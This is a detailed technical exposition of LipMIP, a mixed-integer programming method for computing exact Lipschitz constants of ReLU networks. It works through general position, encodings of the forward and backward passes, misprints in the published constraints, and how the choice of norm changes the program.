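For deep networks, the equality in Theorem 2 is slightly too strong. One counterexample is max(0, x1) + max(0, x2 − 2 max(0, x1)), whose two kinks cross at the origin, as general position requires. The chain rule there gives the vectors (s(1 − 2t), t), where s and t are the slopes chosen for the inner and outer ReLU. None of these equals (1/4, 1/2), which is in the generalised Jacobian because it is a weighted average of the true gradients (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The chain-rule set still lies inside the generalised Jacobian and contains all its corners. Since a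 norm is largest at a corner, the formula for the Lipschitz constant still holds.

A reviewer of Jordan and Dimakis's paper questioned whether general position could replace regularity, a standard condition for the chain rule to be exact. Convex functions are regular, but ReLU networks often aren't. Tian and So (2023), in *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks*, give the example max(0, x) − max(0, y), where neither the function nor its negative is regular. The chain rule is still exact for this function because its kinks cross at right angles, so all four combinations of active and inactive ReLUs occur. The reviewer accepted the general position assumption after Jordan and Dimakis replied.

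By Theorem 3, the networks not in general position have measure zero among all networks of a given architecture, so drawing the weights and biases from a continuous distribution produces one with probability zero. The proof adds one neuron at a time. A new neuron can break general position only if its kink contains one of the finitely many flat pieces where earlier kinks meet. Changing the neuron's bias shifts its kink, so this happens only for exceptional values of the bias.

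Other researchers have proved similar results with slightly different definitions. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) shows that the kinks of almost every ReLU network cross properly, both within a layer and between layers. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (Masden, 2022) proves that almost every choice of biases is enough, even if the weights stay fixed. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that the exceptions satisfy at least one of finitely many polynomial equations, so any sufficiently small change to a well-behaved network leaves it well behaved.

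### Lower and upper problems

Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, bound the Lipschitz constant below and above by the optimal values of two maximisation problems. In both, the variables are an input and an activation pattern, and the objective is the norm of the gradient for that pattern.

In the lower problem, every neuron marked on must have a strictly positive pre-activation, and every neuron marked off a strictly negative one. This excludes kinks, so each permitted pattern belongs to a region with some volume. In the upper problem the pre-activations may also be zero. Sbihi and colleagues prove that, for every ReLU network,

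lower value ≤ Lipschitz constant ≤ upper value.

The lower value equals the constant whenever the kinks have zero volume, and all three numbers are equal if the network is in general position. Binary variables are enough to represent the slopes, because the norm is convex in each slope and so reaches its maximum at 0 or 1. Allowing slopes between 0 and 1 would not raise the upper value.

Their first example is

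f(x) = max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x).

This function equals x − 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. If a1 and a2 indicate whether the two neurons are on, the chain rule gives a slope of a1 + a2. Only the first neuron is on when x > 1, and only the second when x < 1, so the lower value is 1. At x = 1 both pre-activations are zero, so the upper problem allows a1 = a2 = 1, which gives a value of 2.

Solvers cannot handle the strict inequalities of the lower problem, so Sbihi and colleagues introduce a margin ε. They require (a − 1/2) · z ≥ ε for each neuron with state a and pre-activation z, which keeps z at least 2ε away from zero. As ε shrinks, the value of the margin problem never falls, and it equals the lower problem's value once ε is small enough. In the example, every positive ε gives the correct value of 1.

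If ε is too large, the problem can exclude the steepest region. Their second example, max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1), has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 0 elsewhere. The margin problem includes a point in the sloping region only if x + 1 ≥ 2ε and 1 − x ≥ 2ε. When ε = 0.5, only x = 0 satisfies both conditions. When ε is larger, no point does, and the problem's value falls from 1 to 0. A safe ε depends on the size of the steepest region, which the user usually doesn't know in advance. Sbihi and colleagues derive quadratic programs from these problems but leave numerical tests to later work.

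Another reviewer of Jordan and Dimakis pointed out that the paper offers no way to check whether a given network is in general position. The two problems help with this. If the margin problem and the upper problem give the same value, that value is the exact constant. A faster check is to take the best pattern from the upper problem and look for an input that has this pattern with every pre-activation nonzero. Because the pattern is fixed, this takes one linear program. In the running example, the pattern (1, 0) passes because it holds wherever x1 + x2 > 1. If the check fails, the upper value may or may not be too large.

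The same reviewer noted that adding random noise to the weights would put a network into general position, but might reduce its accuracy. Noise can also change the Lipschitz constant substantially, as the running example shows when both biases change from −1 to other values:

| Bias of both neurons | Where both neurons can count as on | True L-infinity constant | Upper value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | nowhere | 2 | 2 |
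| 0 | only on the line x1 + x2 = 0, where both pre-activations are zero | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | between the lines x1 + x2 = −1 and x1 + x2 = 1 | 4 | 4 |

With zero biases, the function is x1 + x2 and its constant is 2. Even a tiny positive bias creates a thin strip where both neurons are on, which raises the true constant to 4. Symmetric random noise on the two biases would create such a strip half the time. In those cases, LipMIP would compute the exact constant of the altered network, which is twice that of the original.

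### Networks outside general position

Designers can produce networks that are not in general position by setting parameters to special values, even though such parameters have measure zero. For example, some networks have no biases. At the origin, every pre-activation in such a network is zero, so all its kinks meet there. If it has more neurons than inputs, it cannot be in general position. In the upper problem, the origin is compatible with every pattern. If the region contains the origin, the constraints on the input therefore exclude no patterns, and the program returns the largest gradient norm over all 2^n patterns of the network's n neurons.

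A network with two inputs and three neurons shows the effect:

f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) − max(0, x1 + x2).

Six of the eight patterns occur on regions with nonzero area, and their gradients are (0, 0) (twice), (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The L-infinity and L1 constants are therefore both 1. At the origin, the upper problem also allows the first two neurons to be on without the third, which gives (1, 1), or the third alone, which gives (−1, −1). The upper value for the L-infinity constant is therefore 2, double the true value. For the L1 constant it is still 1, because the largest absolute entry is still 1.

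A margin works well for bias-free networks if the input region is the whole space. Doubling the input doubles every pre-activation, so each linear region contains points as far from the kinks as the margin requires. Sbihi and colleagues conclude that every positive ε gives the lower value. However, LipMIP needs a bounded input region, where ε can again be too large.

For a network with one hidden layer, Tian and So give an exact test for whether the chain rule is correct at a point. They split the neurons whose kinks pass through the point into those with positive output weights and those with negative ones. The chain rule is correct if and only if the spans of the two groups' weight vectors share only the zero vector. (A group's span is the set of all vectors you can get by scaling and adding its members.) A bias-free network with more neurons than inputs and output weights of both signs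 fails this test at the origin, unless its weight vectors are specially aligned. If all the output weights have the same sign, the network passes, even if it is not in general position.

The test also covers duplicated neurons. Two copies whose output weights have the same sign cause no error, because marking only one as on gives an average of true gradients. Opposite signs do cause errors. For example, 3 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x) equals max(0, x), so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but at x = 0 the upper problem can mark the first copy as on and the second as off, which gives 3.

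Pruning removes connections by setting their weights to zero, which can leave a neuron whose incoming weights are all zero. Its pre-activation then equals its bias at every input. Under Grigsby and Lindsey's definitions, the neuron has no kink if the bias is nonzero. If the bias is zero, the kink fills the whole input space and general position fails. This doesn't affect the upper value, because the neuron's gradient is zero whether it counts as on or off. But the lower problem has no solution, because no input gives this neuron a nonzero pre-activation.

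Sometimes every neuron in a layer is off throughout some region. The next layer's pre-activations there equal its biases, so nonzero biases cause no difficulty. With zero biases, both bounds can be wrong. Consider

f(x) = max(0, −x) + max(0, −max(0, x)).

The last term is always zero, so f equals max(0, −x) and its Lipschitz constant is 1. For negative x, the outer ReLU of the last term has a pre-activation of exactly zero, so the lower problem excludes the entire region where f slopes. Only the flat region is left, so the lower value is 0. At x = 0, the upper problem allows all three ReLUs to be on, which gives a slope of −2 and an upper value of 2. With more inputs, this can happen along the whole boundary of the region where the layer is off, so choosing a region away from the origin does not always prevent it.

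Numerical tolerances somewhat widen the set of difficult networks. Solvers accept very small constraint violations, so they can treat kinks that nearly meet as if they met.

In all these cases, the upper value is still a valid bound over a convex region, up to the solver's tolerances, so robustness certificates based on it remain safe. An inflated value does more harm when researchers use it as the true constant to judge other methods, because it makes valid upper bounds look tighter than they are and lower bounds look looser.

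## Writing the forward and backward pass as a mixed-integer program

The program for the running example is short because both entries of the gradient are a1 + a2. In a deeper network, each entry of the gradient is a sum over all the paths from the corresponding input to the output, and a path contributes only if every neuron on it is on. With three layers of 20 neurons, there are 8,000 paths per input, each with its own product of three binary variables. LipMIP avoids listing the paths by computing the gradient inside the mixed-integer program one layer at a time, as backpropagation does.

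### The two passes

In the forward pass, a layer with weights W and biases b takes the previous layer's outputs h_prev (for the first layer, these are the inputs x) and computes

z = W h_prev + b, then h = max(0, z).

The network's output is c · h, where h comes from the last hidden layer.

The backward pass gives each neuron two more numbers: t, the rate at which the network's output changes with the neuron's output h, and y, the rate at which it changes with the neuron's pre-activation z. A neuron that is on copies its pre-activation, so y = t. A neuron that is off does not respond to small changes, so y = 0. In both cases

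y = a · t,

where a is the neuron's state, 1 or 0. In the last hidden layer, t is the vector of output weights c. One layer further back,

t_prev = Wᵀ y.

At the first layer, this step gives the gradient g with respect to the inputs.

Jordan and Dimakis build both passes from three operations. An affine operation multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. A conditional operation sets the state a from the sign of z. A switch multiplies a number by a state, which covers both y = a · t and the ReLU, since h = a · z. They show that linear constraints can express each operation, given a lower and an upper bound on every number involved. The program for a chain of operations combines their constraints. When z is exactly zero, the conditional operation allows both states, so the program solves the upper problem described earlier, and its value is exact for networks in general position.

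### Bounds for every quantity

LipMIP gets the bounds by interval propagation. Suppose a layer's inputs lie in a box with centre q and radius r, where r lists half the width of the box in each coordinate. Then the pre-activations lie in a box with

centre Wq + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. To see why, write any input in the box as q + e, where no entry of e is larger in size than the matching entry of r. The row w of W then contributes w · q + b + w · e, and w · e can be no larger in size than |w| · r.

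In the running example, the square [−1,1]² has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). The pre-activations have centre (−1, −1) and radius (2, 2), so both lie in [−3, 1]. ReLU maps an interval [l, u] to [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)], which gives [0, 1] for both outputs. Jordan and Dimakis's general rule for a switch would give [−3, 1], because it lets the switch's state vary independently of the pre-activation. The interval [0, 1] is just as easy to compute and gives tighter bounds in the next layer.

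Intervals propagate through the backward pass in the same way. In the last hidden layer, t equals c. If a neuron's state is undecided and its t lies in [l, u], then its y is either t or 0, so y lies in [min(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. Multiplying by Wᵀ then gives the intervals one layer back, with the same rule for centres and radii. In the example c = (1, −1), so y1 lies in [0, 1], y2 lies in [−1, 0], and each entry of the gradient lies in [0, 2].

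Adding the two upper ends gives 4, the loose bound from earlier. Jordan and Dimakis point out that stopping here gives FastLip, one of the upper bounds that are quick to compute. LipMIP uses the intervals only as constants in its constraints.

### One binary variable per neuron

Let a neuron's pre-activation z lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The constraint that ties its state to its pre-activation is

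l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ ua.

When a = 1, these constraints become 0 ≤ z ≤ u, and when a = 0, they become l ≤ z ≤ 0. They are called big-M constraints because people often write one large constant M in place of l and u.

If a later layer uses the neuron's output h, the program also has to compute h. Huchette and colleagues give the standard form, which uses four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ ua
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

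When a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give h = z, and the first then gives z ≥ 0. When a = 0, the first and third give h = 0, and the second then gives z ≤ 0. The four inequalities therefore already imply the constraint on the state. The first and fourth together give z ≥ l(1 − a), and the second and third give z ≤ ua.

Neurons in the last hidden layer need only the constraint on the state, because their outputs are used only to compute f(x), and the gradient doesn't depend on the value of f(x).

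### Products with a binary variable

The equation y = a · t multiplies two variables, which a linear program does not allow. Because a is binary, four inequalities can replace the product. With l and u now standing for the bounds on t,

- y ≥ t − u(1 − a)
- y ≤ t − l(1 − a)
- y ≥ la
- y ≤ ua

If a = 1, the first two inequalities become y ≥ t and y ≤ t, so y = t. The last two become l ≤ y ≤ u, which holds because t lies in that range. If a = 0, the last two force y = 0, and the first two become t − u ≤ 0 ≤ t − l, which holds because l ≤ t ≤ u. So the inequalities force y = a · t in both cases and exclude no value of t between l and u. The proof does not depend on the signs of l and u.

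These inequalities are also as tight as linear constraints on a single product can be. Take any y, t and a that satisfy them, with a strictly between 0 and 1. This point is a weighted average of two genuine ones:

- with weight a, a neuron that is on, with t and y both equal to y/a
- with weight 1 − a, a neuron that is off, with t equal to (t − y)/(1 − a) and y equal to 0

The last two inequalities keep y/a between l and u, and the first two do the same for (t − y)/(1 − a). Any looseness in the program's relaxation therefore comes from the way neurons interact or from loose values of l and u, not from the form of these four constraints.

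If the bounds l and u are too wide, the program is still correct, but its relaxation is weaker and the search is slower. Bounds that are too narrow exclude actual inputs or gradients, so the solver can return a value below the true Lipschitz constant, in which case the certified radius will be too large.

### The program for the running example

The example has one hidden layer, so t is the constant vector (1, −1) and the products are simply y1 = a1 and y2 = −a2. Both gradient entries equal y1 − y2 = a1 + a2. They are never negative, so the l1 norm is their sum, and the program for the L-infinity constant is

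maximise 2a1 + 2a2
subject to z1 = x1 + x2 − 1 and z2 = −x1 − x2 − 1,
−3(1 − a1) ≤ z1 ≤ a1,
−3(1 − a2) ≤ z2 ≤ a2,
with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, and a1 and a2 each 0 or 1.

The earlier, shorter version left out z1 ≤ a1 and z2 ≤ a2. With these included, each pattern is available only in its own linear region and on that region's boundary:

| Pattern (a1, a2) | Permitted values of x1 + x2 | Objective |
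|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | −2 to −1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | none, since it would have to be at least 1 and at most −1 | none |

The two added constraints leave the relaxation's value at 8/3. Branching on a1 and then a2 proceeds as before and gives an L-infinity constant of 2.

Once a pattern is fixed, the objective is constant, and the remaining linear program only checks whether some input has that pattern.

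### Adding a second layer

To see the product constraints at work, feed the example's output into a third neuron with bias −0.5:

F(x) = max(0, f(x) − 0.5).

The forward pass now needs h1 and h2, since z3 = h1 − h2 − 0.5. Each of the first two neurons gets the four ReLU inequalities with l = −3 and u = 1. Interval propagation puts z3 in [−1.5, 0.5], so neuron 3 gets

−1.5(1 − a3) ≤ z3 ≤ 0.5a3.

Going backward, neuron 3 has t = 1 and y = a3. Multiplying by its weights, 1 and −1, gives neuron 1 a t of a3 and neuron 2 a t of −a3. Now y1 has to equal a1 · a3, and since a3 lies in [0, 1], the four inequalities become

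y1 ≥ a1 + a3 − 1, y1 ≤ a3, y1 ≥ 0 and y1 ≤ a1.

The constraints make y1 equal to 1 when neurons 1 and 3 are both on, and 0 otherwise. In the same way, y2 equals −a2 · a3. Both gradient entries are again y1 − y2, so the program maximises 2(y1 − y2).

If a3 = 0, both products are 0, and so is the objective. If a3 = 1, then z3 must be at least 0, so h1 must be at least 0.5. That requires a1 = 1 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5, and neuron 2 is off in that region. The objective is then 2, which is the L-infinity constant of F on the square. The forward constraints also rule out the pattern with neurons 2 and 3 on and neuron 1 off, because f is never positive when only neuron 2 is on.

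With more layers, t is a sum of many earlier products instead of a single state times a weight. The constraints stay the same, and each neuron still needs only one product, however many paths pass through it.

### What the backward pass adds

Programs that verify robustness contain only the forward pass. In the version Huchette and colleagues describe, the objective is the score of a chosen wrong class minus the score of the right one, and the input must stay close to the original image. This objective is linear in the last layer's outputs, so the binary variables are needed only to compute those outputs correctly. The solver can stop once it has determined whether the maximum is positive.

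A Lipschitz constant depends on a network's slopes, which its outputs alone do not determine. LipMIP keeps the forward pass to allow only ReLU activation patterns that some input produces, then reuses the same binary variables to compute the gradient. Jordan and Dimakis present this as their extension of earlier mixed-integer programs for verification.

The reuse means that the backward pass adds no binary variables of its own. For a network with d inputs, one output and N unstable hidden neurons, of which m are in the last hidden layer, the counts are:

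| | Forward pass only | Forward and backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Binary variables | N | N |
| Continuous variables | d + 2N | 2d + 4N − 3m |
| Big-M and product inequalities | 4N | 8N − 6m |

The continuous variables in the right-hand column are the inputs and gradient entries (2d), one pre-activation per neuron (N), and h, t and y for every neuron outside the last hidden layer. The running example has 6 continuous variables, 2 binary variables and 4 inequalities. Its extension F has 13 continuous variables, 3 binary variables and 18 inequalities.

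One of Jordan and Dimakis's test networks, which distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, has 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons each. If all 60 neurons are unstable, a forward program for the difference between the network's two logits has 60 binary variables, 904 continuous variables and 240 inequalities. Including the backward pass raises the totals to 1,748 continuous variables and 360 inequalities but adds no binary variables. Linear equations define z, t and g, so a solver can eliminate most of the continuous variables by substitution. These totals exclude the norm of the gradient, whose absolute values or maximum can require more binary variables.

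The counts also apply only to the compact ReLU form. Combining Jordan and Dimakis's general operations directly takes ten inequalities per neuron, with two for the state, four for h and four for y.

These products stay linear only because the network's weights are constants. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) also puts a forward and a backward pass into one program and reuses the binary variables, but it models training, to find how much damage an attacker can do by altering a few training examples. Since the weights then depend on the altered data, the program multiplies continuous variables by each other, and its constraints become quadratic. The experiments used a single linear layer. On 100 training points in two dimensions, the solver proved its answer optimal within an hour only when the attacker could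 flip at most five labels.

### Misprints in the published constraints

Anyone who implements LipMIP from the paper should not copy inequalities (71) and (72) in its appendix. They are supposed to tie a neuron's state to its pre-activation, and in the notation used here they read

z ≥ (a − 1)u and z ≤ a(1 − l) − 1.

Substituting the two states shows what goes wrong:

| State | Correct range of z | Range under the printed pair |
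|---|---|---|
| On (a = 1) | 0 to u | 0 to −l |
| Off (a = 0) | l to 0 | −u to −1 |

The printed pair of constraints excludes every pre-activation between −1 and 0, because a neuron there can be neither on nor off. It also excludes pre-activations below −u and, if u is larger than −l, those above −l. When u is less than 1, the neuron cannot be off.

In the running example, l = −3 and u = 1, so a neuron can be off only if its pre-activation is exactly −1. The two pre-activations always add up to −2, so if neuron 1 is on, z1 is at least 0 and z2 is at most −2, which the printed pair does not allow. The same argument rules out neuron 2 being on. Only the pattern (0, 0) is feasible, at inputs where x1 + x2 = 0, and the program returns a Lipschitz constant of 0 instead of 2. This error is dangerous because a constant of 0 would certify every prediction on the square.

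The values of l and u seem to be swapped. Replacing u with −l and l with −u in the inequalities fixes everything except the −1. Keeping the −1 can still give wrong answers, because "less than 0" and "at most −1" are equivalent only for whole numbers, and pre-activations are not whole numbers. For example, the function max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1) has slope 1 between −1 and 1, so its Lipschitz constant on the interval from 0.5 to 2 is 1. On this interval the second neuron's pre-activation, x − 1, never falls below −0.5, so the program can't mark that neuron as off and returns 0.

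The standard constraint l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ ua avoids these problems. Sosnin and colleagues use a close relative to record which of two classes a model predicts:

l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ ua − ε(1 − a),

where ε is a small positive number that settles ties at zero. A prediction needs such a rule because a model has to choose one class. For a Lipschitz constant it is safer to leave ε out, because, like the margin discussed earlier, it can exclude the steepest region.

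In the same appendix, the printed recursion for the gradient multiplies by a layer's states and its weight matrix in the wrong order, so the dimensions do not match. The order given above is correct: first t_prev = Wᵀ y, then a product with the earlier layer's states. The appendix also reduces twelve inequalities to four for any function with a single breakpoint. For ReLU, these four ensure that h equals either z or 0, but not that it equals the correct one. For example, they allow h = −1 at z = −1, so the constraint on the state is also needed.

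The published results came from running code, so the misprints do not show that those results are wrong. On the digit networks, the largest gradient norm among 1,000 sampled points was on average about 42% below LipMIP's value. A program that wrongly excluded many patterns would probably return a value below the largest sampled gradient norm, so this is some evidence that the experiments used correct constraints. The code is public in the repository *LipMIP + ZLip* (revbucket, 2020), which uses PyTorch for the networks and Gurobi for the mixed-integer programs and includes tutorials. The running example is a quick test for any implementation, since its L-infinity constant on [−1,1]² should be 2.

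### Stable neurons and tighter bounds

A neuron needs a binary variable only if its bounds l and u have opposite signs. If l is at least 0, the neuron is on throughout the region, so h = z and y = t. If u is at most 0, it is off throughout, so h and y are both 0. In either case the neuron is stable, and these equations replace its binary variable and all its inequalities. Luo and colleagues describe the same sorting of neurons in FastLip.

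On the smaller square [−0.4, 0.4]², interval propagation bounds both pre-activations of the running example within [−1.8, −0.2], so both neurons are stable and nothing remains to optimise. Shrinking the region generally makes more neurons stable, which is one reason local constants are easier to compute than constants over large regions.

The methods differ when the upper bound u on a neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero. Jordan and Dimakis fix a neuron as off only if u is strictly negative, while Luo and colleagues also count it as always off if u = 0. On [−0.5, 0.5]², both pre-activations lie in [−2, 0]. The first rule leaves both neurons undecided, so the program returns 2, while the second rule gives 0. The constant is 0 on the closed square but 2 on any slightly larger open set. Treating u = 0 as off is always valid for the region itself, since the neuron's output is zero everywhere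 in it.

Interval propagation can miss stable neurons because it does not account for how the neurons in a layer depend on each other. Suppose a second-layer neuron has pre-activation h1 + h2 − 1.5, with h1 and h2 from the running example. Both outputs lie in [0, 1], so the computed interval is [−1.5, 0.5] and the neuron appears unstable. But neurons 1 and 2 are never on together, so h1 + h2 never exceeds 1. The pre-activation is therefore at most −0.5, and the neuron is always off.

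We can detect this with a linear program. If a1 and a2 may take any value from 0 to 1, the ReLU inequalities imply h1 ≤ (z1 + 3)/4 and h2 ≤ (z2 + 3)/4. Since z1 + z2 = −2, adding these gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1. The new neuron's pre-activation is therefore at most −0.5, so we can drop its binary variable. Solving small optimisation problems like this one to improve l and u is called optimisation-based bound tightening. It requires up to two extra problems per neuron, one for each bound, so it saves time only if it shortens the main search by more than the time spent solving them.

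The ReLU constraints can also be made tighter. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a framework for certifying training procedures, describes big-M as the simplest of several formulations. Huchette and colleagues explain that big-M constraints give the tightest possible relaxation for a neuron with one input but not for one with several. A larger formulation, with separate copies of the neuron's inputs for its active and inactive states, achieves the tightest relaxation for any single neuron, but the added variables often make it slower than expected. Intermediate formulations copy sums of groups of inputs and can outperform both big-M and the larger formulation. The solver can also start with big-M and add inequalities only when the relaxed solution violates them.

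These improvements apply to a network that is already trained. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) instead adds training penalties on the number of unstable neurons, the size of the big-M constants, or both. Both quantities strongly affect how hard the resulting mixed-integer program is to solve, but ordinary training does not directly control them.

### Bounded regions and global constants

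LipMIP needs a bounded region because every big-M and product constraint contains finite bounds l and u. Over the whole plane, for example, x1 + x2 − 1 has no largest or smallest value, so it has no finite l or u. The region can be any bounded polytope, not only a box. Interval propagation then starts from a box that contains the polytope, and the polytope's own inequalities go into the program as constraints on x. A ball in the l2 norm is not a polytope, so LipMIP would need a polytope that encloses it, and the result would be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant over the ball.

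Requiring a bounded input domain is not a limitation for many applications. For example, pixel values have a fixed range, so the Lipschitz constant over that range covers every possible image. Jordan and Dimakis note that a local method can serve as a global one when applied to the full input domain.

To approximate the global constant, one experiment maximised the l1 norm of the gradient over a box of radius 1000 around the origin for 5,000 random networks, each with ten inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so a large enough box intersects all of them and gives the global constant. But the required size is usually unknown, and a box that is too small gives only a lower bound.

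In the running example, any square [−R, R]² with R greater than 0.5 reaches a sloping region and gives the global L-infinity constant of 2. If both biases were −5000 instead of −1, the network would slope only where x1 + x2 is above 5000 or below −5000. A box of radius 1000 contains no such points, so the program would return 0 even though the global constant would still be 2. Networks without biases don't have this problem, because every box around the origin intersects all their linear regions. Their upper value may still be too large, for the reason given earlier.

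A bigger box also makes the program harder to solve. With R = 1000, the original example's pre-activations lie in [−2001, 1999], and the relaxation's value rises from 8/3 to about 3.998, close to the 4 obtained by treating the neurons separately. Large constants also magnify rounding errors. If a solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero, the constraint z ≤ 1999a allows a pre-activation of about 0.02 in a neuron the solver treats as off. A box no larger than the application requires gives tighter bounds and smaller rounding errors.

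## How the choice of norm changes the program

The running example hides a difficulty, because its gradient entries are never negative and the l1 norm is just their sum. Changing the output weight of neuron 2 from −1 to 2 gives a more typical network:

q(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + 2 max(0, −x1 − x2 − 1).

Both gradient entries are now a1 − 2a2. They equal 1 where neuron 1 is on and −2 where neuron 2 is on, so on [−1,1]² the L-infinity constant is 4 and the L1 constant is 2. A program that maximised g1 + g2 would return 2 instead of 4, because both entries are negative in the steeper region. The objective has to be |g1| + |g2|, but a linear objective cannot contain absolute values.

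### The L-infinity constant: one sign variable per input

Interval propagation gives each gradient entry g a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If l is at least 0, then |g| = g, and if u is at most 0, then |g| = −g. Otherwise the sign is unknown, and the program needs a binary variable s for it, plus a continuous variable w that takes the place of |g|:

- w ≤ g − 2l(1 − s)
- w ≤ −g + 2us

With s = 1, the first inequality becomes w ≤ g. The second becomes w ≤ 2u − g, which has no further effect because g ≤ u. With s = 0, the second becomes w ≤ −g and the first has no effect. The solver maximizes w, so it picks the sign that allows the larger value, which is |g|. The L-infinity constant is the maximum of the sum of all the w's. For q, where l = −2 and u = 1, the maximum is 4, with neuron 2 on and s = 0 for both entries.

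Jordan and Dimakis write |g| as max(0, g) + max(0, −g), which takes two binary variables per entry, but note that their four-inequality encoding for functions with one breakpoint is more efficient. The flaw that makes this encoding unsafe for a ReLU is harmless here because, although it allows w, the variable representing |g|, to equal either g or −g, maximisation selects the larger one.

The sign variables also loosen the LP relaxation. If s can take any value from 0 to 1, the two inequalities let w rise to the line from (l, −l) to (u, u). For q this means w ≤ (4 − g)/3, so a gradient entry of 0 can count as 4/3 in the relaxation. The blog post *modeling absolute values* (2012) describes an equivalent method, which splits g into a positive and a negative part and uses a binary variable to force one of them to zero. It warns that solution times tend to be sensitive to the number of integer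 variables.

A network that takes 28-by-28 images as input can need 784 sign variables, far more than the 60 binary variables for the neurons in the digit networks described earlier. The number of distinct cases doesn't grow to match, because each activation pattern has a single gradient, which fixes the sign of every nonzero entry.

### Why minimising would need no binaries

To minimise |g|, a program can minimise a variable w with only the constraints w ≥ g and w ≥ −g, because minimising w lowers it to the larger of g and −g, which is |g|. Engee's *Tips and tricks*, a guide to writing mixed-integer programs, warns that such reformulations fail when the absolute value is maximised. The two constraints bound w only from below, so it could grow without limit.

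Adding a linear upper limit doesn't solve the problem, because the feasible set of a linear program is convex and so contains the midpoint of any two of its points. The graph of |g| contains (−2, 2) and (1, 1), whose midpoint is (−0.5, 1.5). Any linear program that permits both points therefore also permits the value 1.5 at g = −0.5, where |g| is 0.5. Minimising is easy because the points on or above the graph form a convex set, but the set of points on or below it is not convex, so the binary variable splits it into two convex pieces, one for each sign of g.

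The same reasoning applies to every norm, since all norms are convex.

### The L1 constant: one entry at a time

The L1 constant is the largest |gi| over all regions and all inputs i. The order of the two maximisations doesn't matter, so we can fix an input i, maximise gi, then maximise −gi, and repeat for the other inputs. This takes 2d programs for d inputs, each with a linear objective and no sign variables. For q, the four maxima are 1, 2, 1 and 2, so the L1 constant is 2. If the bounds on gi show that |gi| can't exceed the best value found so far, we can skip the programs for input i.

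A single program can do the same job with selector variables, one for each entry and sign, exactly one of which equals 1. For q, with selectors p1 and p2 for positive slopes and n1 and n2 for negative ones, it is

maximise t
subject to t ≤ gi + 4(1 − pi) and t ≤ −gi + 3(1 − ni) for i = 1, 2,
p1 + p2 + n1 + n2 = 1,

together with the constraints that define the gradient. The selected inequality limits t to one signed slope. The constants 4 and 3 are large enough to make the other inequalities irrelevant, since t never needs to exceed 2.

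Jordan and Dimakis instead build the maximum from pairwise maxima, using max(x, y) = x + max(0, y − x). Solvers can also do the translation. Gurobi's *General Constraints* documents built-in MAX and ABS constraints, which set a variable equal to a maximum or an absolute value.

| Method | Programs | Extra binaries per program | For 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, one sign variable per entry | 1 | up to d | 784 binaries |
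| L1, separate entries | up to 2d | 0 | 1,568 programs |
| L1, selectors | 1 | up to 2d | 1,568 binaries |
| L1, absolute values and pairwise maxima | 1 | up to 2d − 1 | 1,567 binaries |

Computing the L-infinity constant from separate linear objectives as well would take exponentially many of them. *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization* (Knauer, König and Werner, 2013) shows that if a norm's unit ball is a polytope, maximising the norm takes one linear objective per facet, or flat face, of the ball. The l-infinity ball is a cube with 2d facets, which correspond to the 2d programs above. The l1 ball has 2^d facets, one for each combination of signs. Both balls have four facets with two inputs, but with 784 inputs the l-infinity ball has 1,568 and the l1 ball has more than 10^236.

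Published timings don't isolate the effect of the objective. On digit networks of the same size, Jordan and Dimakis report average times of 69.2 seconds for L-infinity constants and 4.6 seconds for L1 constants. But the L-infinity test used l-infinity balls of radius 0.1 as input regions, while the L1 test used l1 balls of the same radius, which are much smaller.

### Several outputs

If a network has several outputs, its Jacobian G has one row per output, and the Lipschitz constant also depends on the norm β used to measure the output. The size of an output change v is the largest value of z · v over all z in the dual ball of β, the set of vectors with dual norm at most 1. The program can therefore maximize over z as well.

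For a fixed z, z · f(x) is a ReLU network with one output and output weights Cᵀz, where C is the original output weight matrix. Only the starting value of the backward pass changes. The vector t in the last hidden layer, which was the constant c, is now the variable Cᵀz. The program maximises the dual norm of the resulting gradient jointly over x, the activation pattern and z. Because t now varies, the last hidden layer also needs the four product inequalities for y = a · t. No binary variables are needed for z.

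The problem can be written as a mixed-integer linear program when linear constraints can describe the dual ball. The vector z lies in the l1 ball when the outputs are measured in the l-infinity norm, and in the cube with entries between −1 and 1 when they are measured in the l1 norm. Jordan and Dimakis call β a linear norm if its dual ball has a mixed-integer linear description.

The follow-up paper *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) measures the output of image-generating networks with the l1 norm. The dual ball of the l1 norm is a cube that contains the dual balls of all other lp norms, so the resulting Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on the constants for those output norms. The bound can be loose, though. If all 784 pixels of an output image change equally, the l1 norm of the change is 784 times its l-infinity norm.

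### The cross-norm

A classifier's certificate depends on differences between logits. The difference between logits i and j is z · f(x) with z = ei − ej, where ei has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Jordan and Dimakis define the cross-norm of v as the largest |z · v| over z in the convex hull of all vectors ei and ei − ej. The Lipschitz constant under this norm is at least that of every logit difference, so dividing the smallest margin by it gives a valid certified radius for any number of classes.

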